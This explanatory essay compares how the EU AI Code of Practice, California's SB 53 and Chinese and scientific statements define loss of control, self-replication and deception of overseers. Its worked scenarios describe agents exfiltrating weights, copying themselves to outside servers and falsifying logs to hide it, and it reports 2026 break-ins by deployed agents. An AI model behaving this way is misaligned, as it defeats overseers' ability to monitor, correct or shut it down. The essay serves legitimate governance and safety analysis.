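# Loss of control and self-replication as risk categories in Chinese and Western frontier AI frameworks

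## What loss of control, self-replication and deception of overseers mean

Researchers and regulators use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The term usually appears alongside two others. Self-replication means that an AI system makes a separate working copy of itself without human help. Deceptive evasion of oversight means that a system misleads its developers, testers or monitors and so avoids their checks or correction. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried about loss of control before the technology existed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the science published in February 2026, notes. Official texts have begun to address it only recently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the California statute SB 53 and China's AI Safety Governance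 Framework all name some version of it, as do the safety policies of several leading developers.

### How the three ideas connect

The feared scenario starts with an agent, meaning an AI model with tools and permission to carry out multi-step tasks under little supervision. The agent obtains more computing power or money than its operators intended and copies itself onto machines that its developer does not run. Meanwhile, it gives false accounts of its activity so that nobody intervenes while it is still easy to do so. By the time someone shuts down the original, the copies are running elsewhere and can't all be shut down at once.

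A model can be copied because it consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory. Anyone with those files and powerful enough hardware can run the model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides replication into exfiltration, which is getting the weights out, and adaptation to the new surroundings. Both depend on situational awareness, the model's ability to apply knowledge about itself and the machine it runs on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own aims and actions. In this literature, calling a model's behaviour deceptive makes no claim about an inner life.

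Resource acquisition, replication and deception don't necessarily lead to loss of control, and control can be lost without them. Suppose a hospital group puts an agent in charge of ordering its supplies. One night the agent rents extra server time on the group's account, starts a second copy of itself there to clear a backlog, and falsely logs that nothing unusual happened. In the morning an accountant queries the bill, a technician deletes the copy, and by noon the agent is shut down. The group never lost control of the agent, even though it had acquired resources, replicated and deceived its overseers. Now suppose instead that the agent runs for five years as one copy on one known machine and reports everything truthfully, while the group lays off its purchasing staff. When the orders start to go wrong, the managers know how to shut the agent down but don't dare to, because the wards would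 run out of drugs within days.

Specialists call the second half of that story passive loss of control, and they disagree about whether it should count as loss of control at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both the passive kind and the active kind, in which AI systems undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its main discussion to the active kind. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject seldom define control before discussing its loss. They offer a broader definition, in which control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and with systems far below superhuman ability. But the definition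 covers so many ordinary failures that a regulator could hardly use it to single out a special class of danger.

Replication is the most disputed link. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls it "the essential step" for AI to outsmart human beings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, notes that researchers disagree about whether it is strictly necessary. "Essential" seems too strong. Copying itself is the obvious route for a system whose operators are able and willing to turn it off, but a system would not need to do so if people depended on it too much to shut it down.

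### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do when left to act. Stix and colleagues describe capability as behaviour under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, and propensity as behaviour in real deployment.

An early experiment shows that a model's ability to do something can differ widely from its inclination to do it. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the evaluation group now called METR. One task was to obtain a consenting student's university login through a fraudulent email. The models often refused such requests because their developers had trained them to. The human overseers edited the refusal, replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence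 announcing a plan, and let the model continue. In one run they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The team said it wanted to measure ability, so the results show what the agents could do when testers intervened, but not what they would have done unprompted.

*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, holds that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the deployment environment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud servers, for example, has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses a similar division into means, motive and opportunity, borrowed from criminal investigation. It examined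 agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for starting small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against countermeasures, though METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

Official lists often mix abilities with tendencies. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU Code, in the text around its definition, lists abilities such as self-replication alongside behaviours such as power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. A tester can show an ability with one success, but needs many trials in conditions that resemble ordinary use to show a tendency.

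### Three degrees of loss of control

Definitions also differ over how severe a loss of control must be. The EU Code refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" but does not specify whether they can regain it. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's wording covers this case because nobody could reliably direct the agent at that moment, but the report's definition excludes it because the agent was easy to stop.

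To sort such cases they propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The deleted database is one; another is an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people get the systems offline.
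- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is maximal and permanent, above all human extinction.

The scheme came from a literature review of 130 works. The team found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate their cost. They placed each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. This is the threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to mark national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Eight scenarios fell in the bounded range and four in the strict range. None fell below the line, so the team infers that deviation is not loss of control in the proper sense.

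That inference is weaker than it looks, because people who write about AI catastrophe focus on severe harms, and a search of their work will turn up few scenarios with little economic damage. The team also used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so their graph cannot show a harm that is small but unstoppable, or one that is vast but over in a day. The names are still useful. Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations, and that conflating them invites overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones.

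### The six elements of a threat model

A threat model explains how a harm would come about. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes threat models as plausible pathways by which advanced systems may cause catastrophic harm, and says that companies draw on them to set danger thresholds. A usable threat model answers six questions: what acts, what triggers it, what steps lead to the harm, what the harm is, what sign would warn of it, and what response is planned. The table applies these questions to a hypothetical case from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information.

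| Element | In the scenario from *Signals in the Noise* |
|---|---|
| What acts | A frontier agent (one at or near the highest capability) inside a major laboratory's research infrastructure |
| Trigger | A routine update to its reward function, the score that steers its training |
| Steps | Legitimate-looking requests for more computing power; weights sent to outside cloud servers with compromised credentials; gradual copying |
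| Harm | "Significant harm" through accumulated resources; the definition leaves the kind open |
| Warning sign | Unusual consumption of resources |
| Response | Researchers try to isolate the system, too late: several copies already run elsewhere |

The elements constrain one another, and the response is the one that depends most on the rest. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, which arises from overdependence or from many systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt a stock market, because breaking the connection ends the problem. An adversarial system adapts and may leave dormant copies behind, so he proposes planned escalation, from closer monitoring up to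 shutting down power infrastructure. A document that does not specify what is acting gives readers no basis for choosing between these responses. Warning signs need to be equally specific. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades them in five levels, starting with normal operation, where there are no indicators in research, testing or production.

Even specialists have few detailed threat models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of them among the main gaps in the evidence. These six elements are the basis for comparing the documents below. A borrowed label is a risk term that a text takes from elsewhere without the threat model, tests or duties that gave it meaning there.

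### Four kinds of document

The legal force of a term such as "loss of control" depends on the kind of document it appears in. A statute such as SB 53 binds every company within its scope, and the state can enforce it. A code of practice such as the EU's details how companies can meet a law's broader duties, and companies choose whether to sign it. China's framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is non-binding standards guidance. Developers and laboratories also write their own frameworks, stating which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. These kinds of document overlap, because SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks, although the thresholds in them are the ones the developers use.

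### Where the terms come from

Autonomous replication became a test category in 2023, through the METR work already described. Kinniment and colleagues defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities together: making money, using it to obtain computing power, installing the system's own weights and scaffold on new machines and improving them, and recognising when a strategy has failed and changing it. They tested four agents on twelve component tasks, from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small model. The agents completed only the easiest, and the team warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation.

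The team deliberately left escape from the developer out of the definition, so that the threshold would still be meaningful if someone had stolen or leaked the weights. They wanted to set limits on risk. Once a system can sustain and multiply itself, an evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might accomplish over years, which can't be determined with a short test.

The vocabulary appeared in a joint Chinese and Western statement in March 2024. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The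 organisers report in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and that the officials expressed enthusiasm.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five limits that no AI system should cross: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. The replication line forbids a capability, since no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A model can therefore breach this line on instruction in a laboratory, even if it has never done anything similar in use. The power-seeking line instead forbids conduct, saying that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The deception line also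 forbids a capability, that of consistently misleading designers or regulators about the system's likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers and calls for registration of large models, but it does not explain how a breach would lead to catastrophe.

Chinese researchers openly adopted the Western test category. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a second paper from Fudan, traces the threat model to METR's work of July 2023 and identifies which of METR's twelve tasks bear on self-replication. The Fudan experiments are narrower. Pan and colleagues count a replication as successful when a running AI system creates another that has the same functions, keeps running and is separate from the original. They do not test for earning money or buying computing power,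 which make up half of METR's original list.

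## The EU Code of Practice: loss of control as a risk every signatory must assess

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It leaves the method largely open. Thirteen independent experts worked out the method in a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The rules on loss of control are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, published in July 2025.

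### Who it covers and what a signature changes

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have one. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, more than that estimate, because smaller developers may sign too. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

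Article 55 still binds Meta. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while other providers must show compliance "through other means". Bertuzzi adds that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

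Signing the Code also commits a company to assess the risk of loss of control for every covered model, a duty that the articles of the Act do not contain. A company that has not signed could try to argue that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, but a signatory has given up that argument and must at least carry out the assessment.

### What the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026

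The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

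The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay any of the measures described above. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms those dates and lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must now address.

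The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations that summer, the office questioned both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, calls these cases "loss-of-control incidents". The Commission evidently uses the term for events that people managed to stop,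 not only for an irreversible catastrophe.

Whether the Act covers such events is disputed, because an agent can escape while its developer is still testing it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that the duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers have raised the same objection to the Commission's inquiry. The Code is broader because its signatories accept that they should assess and mitigate risks both before and after release, including during development. They have therefore promised to watch for loss of control at a stage when the AI Office may have no power to punish a failure.

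### The definition and its eight sources

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They then list eight sources from which it "may emerge":

- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, such as a model's ability to recognise that it is under evaluation
- self-replication
- self-improvement
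- deception
- resistance to goal modification
- power-seeking behaviour
- autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems

Loss of control is one of four "specified systemic risks". The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

The sources of risk are all features of a model. They do not include passive loss of control through overdependence, although a separate list of background factors includes the level of human oversight. The Code therefore mainly addresses active loss of control.

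Under the Code, self-replication is a factor that contributes to loss of control rather than a separate risk category. The Code lists fourteen capabilities as sources of risk, and one item covers self-replication, self-improvement and the ability of a model to modify its own computing environment. Power-seeking and harmful resistance to goal modification are in a separate list of ten propensities. A model's ability to copy itself does not in itself breach the Code, but it is evidence about whether people could lose control of the model. Under the 2024 IDAIS statement, by contrast, the ability to replicate without human approval crosses a red line by itself.

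The glossary doesn't define self-replication, so each signatory decides what counts. It does define deception, in nearly the same words as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and gives the example of a model that detects a test and deliberately under-performs. It also defines self-exfiltration, which occurs when a model accesses or transfers its own weights "from their secure storage". A model that moves its weights to an outside server has exfiltrated itself even if the copy never runs. A model can also replicate without exfiltrating anything, by starting a working copy from files its operators gave it. The distinction matters much less for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and the Code's security duties end once the weights are public.

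The definition is thin when measured against the six elements of a threat model. It identifies a model as the actor and lists contributing factors, but gives no trigger, order of events or particular harm. The definitions of cyber offence and of chemical or biological risk are fuller, since they describe malicious people who use a model to carry out an attack. For loss of control, the Code leaves most of the detail to signatories, who must specify the "pathways" by which the risk might materialise. One company could comply by describing a model that steals its own weights, and another by describing a model that quietly sabotages the training of its successor. The term is not a borrowed label in the sense defined above, because tests and duties come with it, but companies that use it may fear different things.

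### How the category changed during drafting

Replication was more prominent in the AI Act than in the final Code. Recital 110 of the Act, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, mentions models making copies of themselves as a separate risk alongside problems of control. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, treated loss of control and the automation of AI research as separate systemic risks. The final version of the chapter treats replication and the autonomous creation of AI as sources of a single risk.

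The surrounding structure also became simpler. Four groups wrote the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), three of them covering risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. The draft warned that even passages left unchanged might be revised later. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combined the work of those three groups into one safety and security section, which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. That section both named the risks and set out the duties that follow from them.

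### The assessment cycle, applied to a model that can copy itself

Suppose a company is preparing to release a new model. In one test, staff give the model its own weight files, a login to a second server and an instruction to copy itself. The model gets a working copy running in 6 of 20 attempts. In 500 ordinary coding tasks, it never tries to copy itself.

The company needs a written policy, called a Framework, at least two weeks before release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Framework to the safety policies that developers already had. The first step under the Framework is to identify the risks. Loss of control is on the list whatever the test showed, but the result affects the scenarios that staff must write. One scenario might be that the model, working as a coding agent in the company's data centre, copies its weights to a rented server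 during a long job and nobody notices for a week.

Next, the company analyses the risk by gathering outside information, such as records of past incidents, and testing the model further. Six successes in 20 may understate the model's abilities, so testers must use the best available techniques to draw them out and must guard against deliberate under-performance. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. An outside team might, for example, build a better scaffold and get 13 copies in 20 attempts. The company then works out what else would have to happen for the scenario to come true. The model would have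 to reach the weights without help, find a server, pay for it and avoid detection. Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either in figures or with only a word such as "moderate".

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company applies tiers that it has written itself. They must be measurable, refer to capabilities and include at least one level that the model has not reached. Imagine that this company has three:

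| Tier | What the model can do | This model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy itself when given the weights and a server | Reached |
| 2 | Obtain the weights and a server without help | Not reached |
| 3 | Keep copies running while people try to remove them | Not reached |

The company must leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something and the model may improve after release. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not develop, release or use the model further until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. This is the Code's strongest obligation, but it is also the easiest to weaken because the drafters set no tiers for loss of control. Another company could treat everything below tier 3 as acceptable, and the AI Office would have to argue that the company's justification was inadequate.

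The company next adds protections, which can include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and widening access in stages. For security, the Code classes a model as a possible insider threat, in the same entry as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The recommended measures include sandboxes around the model, a register of every place where its weights are stored, and an alert whenever someone or something copies them to an unmanaged device. The company then repeats the assessment with the protections in place.

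A company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases the model, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to complete it. The report must contain the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and the reasons why the company considers the risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For loss of control, one condition might be that the model learns to rent servers by itself. The company must update the report if such a condition occurs, and normally every six months if the model is among its most capable. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

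Three months later, an engineer discovers that an agent built on the model has moved the weights to an outside server. This is self-exfiltration, which the Code treats as a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must send an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline would be two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If the sandbox had stopped the agent before it reached the weights, this would have been a near miss, which requires no five-day report but can be a reason to revise the Model Report. The original test was neither an incident nor a near miss, because staff had handed over the files.

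### Whether the risk is too speculative to regulate

The case against including loss of control is that a regulator should not make companies pay to study an event that nobody has observed. When the Code came out, no model was known to have actually escaped its developer's control, so there was no record from which to calculate a probability. Specialists also had few detailed accounts of how the event would unfold. The Act refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and a critic could say that loss of control through self-replication and power-seeking was neither.

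The Code invokes the precautionary principle, especially for systemic risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". For such risks, signatories agree to consider where research and development are heading as well as what models do today. The effort should also be proportionate to the risk. Precaution is a good reason to require investigation, which is mostly what the Code does. A signatory must assess loss of control but may conclude that its model poses very little risk of it. Precaution is less convincing as a reason to stop a release, because a forecast of future abilities can't show where the limit should be.

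The events of 2026 have weakened the objection. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), written for the United Nations by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assessed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Bengio had also helped to write this risk into the Code as chair of one of its working groups. The 40-member panel defines loss of control almost as the Code does, with "constrain" in place of "modify". It does not predict a severe loss of control or take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. A loss of control that people can contain is now hard to call speculative. But signatories still have no experience to help them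 estimate the probability of an irreversible one, and the AI Office has little to check their estimates against.

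## California's SB 53: evading control and deceiving the developer as legal terms

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU Code lists eight sources of loss of control without specifying the resulting harm, whereas SB 53 defines the harm in numbers of people and dollars but barely describes how a model would cause it. SB 53 also splits the subject between two definitions, one for the risks that companies must plan for and another for the events that they must report.

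### Who the law covers

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the count includes the developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

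SB 53 applies to a company once it begins training, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. California therefore avoids the dispute in Europe over whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes before release.

### Evading control as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

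- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

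The legislature did not define "evading". The verb implies that the model does something, so the clause seems to exclude passive loss of control. The words "or user" widen the clause, because a customer may lose control of an agent that the developer could still disconnect. But evasion matters legally only if someone could foresee that it would lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The phrase "single incident" is hard to apply to the scenario that worried METR's researchers in 2023, in which a system copies itself. If 2,000 copies of a model each stole $1 million from a different company over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but the statute gives no rule for deciding whether this is one incident or 2,000.

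### The events that developers must report

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

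Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm, and it has the most qualifiers. The model must deceive its developer, so an agent that misleads only a customer is not covered. The deception must undermine controls or monitoring, which excludes a false claim about code quality. It must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which again depends on the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

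The exception for evaluations is sensible because, without it, the companies that searched hardest for deception would have the most to report and a reason to search less. But the wording is narrow. If a company tests a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly falsifies its logs, the exception would not apply on a literal reading, because "this behavior" most naturally refers to the deception and the test was designed to elicit hacking. A company could reply that any adversarial test invites all kinds of misbehaviour, and the statute does not settle the point.

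SB 53 does not define "loss of control" either. The legislature's findings, which create no duties, list it with hacking and biological attacks among the catastrophic risks that could come from "malicious uses and malfunctions".

### What follows from the absence of self-replication

Self-replication does not appear in SB 53. The only copying in the text is by third parties to whom a developer has made a model available. A laboratory result like Fudan's therefore triggers no duty. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it can omit self-replication if it judges that copying poses no such risk.

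Replication can still fall under other provisions of the law. A model that copies itself to an outside server may have exfiltrated its weights or evaded control. Large developers must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 does not specify whether the model itself can be an "internal party", so a company's policy on protecting weights could address only transfers by people.

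### Duties and penalties

| Duty | Who owes it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers | Review yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | By the time of deployment |
| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
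| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

The 15-day reports and the internal-use summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

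The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and incident response, but it need not meet any outside safety standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this "a very light-touch approach". A large developer must still comply with its own framework and can be liable for breaking it, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

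The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report an incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This part of the law also applies to smaller models if the employer is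 a frontier developer.

Late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises how few people remained eligible. The law also protects disclosures to only a short list of recipients. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list, so an employee who warned one about a loss of control would have to rely on other laws for protection.

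### Which facts start the reporting clock

Suppose a large developer uses a frontier model as a maintenance agent on its own network, and staff discover the following:

| Day | Discovery | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has copied its weights to a rented server without permission | No, because nobody is hurt |
| 3 | The agent also falsified its activity log to hide the copying from the security team | Yes, by day 18, if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
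| 9 | The copy has disrupted a clinic's computers and a patient has been injured | Yes, by day 24, whatever the company decided on day 3 |
| 10 | The copy is still interfering with the clinic's equipment and patients are in danger | Yes, within 24 hours, to an authority that can act |

Day 3 is the hard case. The security team might say that a model that can hide a working copy of itself has become much more dangerous. The company's lawyers might answer that the copy was idle on a server the company could wipe, and that it had not made a disaster with 50 casualties any more likely. The company makes this judgement first, and the state may never learn of the episode. If staff had instead set up the episode to test whether the agent would falsify its log, they would have nothing to report on day 3.

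The 24-hour rule has a gap because it covers an imminent risk only if the event already qualifies as a "critical safety incident." If the agent had falsified nothing and staff had found the copy on day 8, when it was about to shut down the clinic's equipment, nobody would yet have been injured or deceived. There would be no critical safety incident, and SB 53 would not require a call to the authorities.

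The reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may never trigger it. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have had five days to report the copying discovered on day 1, even if it had injured no one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53, and on to New York

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Its definition of a safety incident covered the escape of a model's weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours,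 even if nobody had been injured.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a weaker version of SB 1047's shutdown duty, which required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but the enacted law does not include it.

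Further amendments in September, made to meet opponents' concerns, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators also deleted a requirement to hire independent auditors starting in 2030, and removed the words "in specific detail" from the duty to describe testing procedures. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

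New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used terms close to SB 1047's, including the escape of model weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments modelled on SB 53, though New York kept a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their agreement is weak evidence of a shared threat model, because SB 53 inspired the other two laws, as Ziosi confirms in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53.

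### Enforcement and reporting since January 2026

The public cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027.

In the one known decision, California took the view that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener said in the article that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

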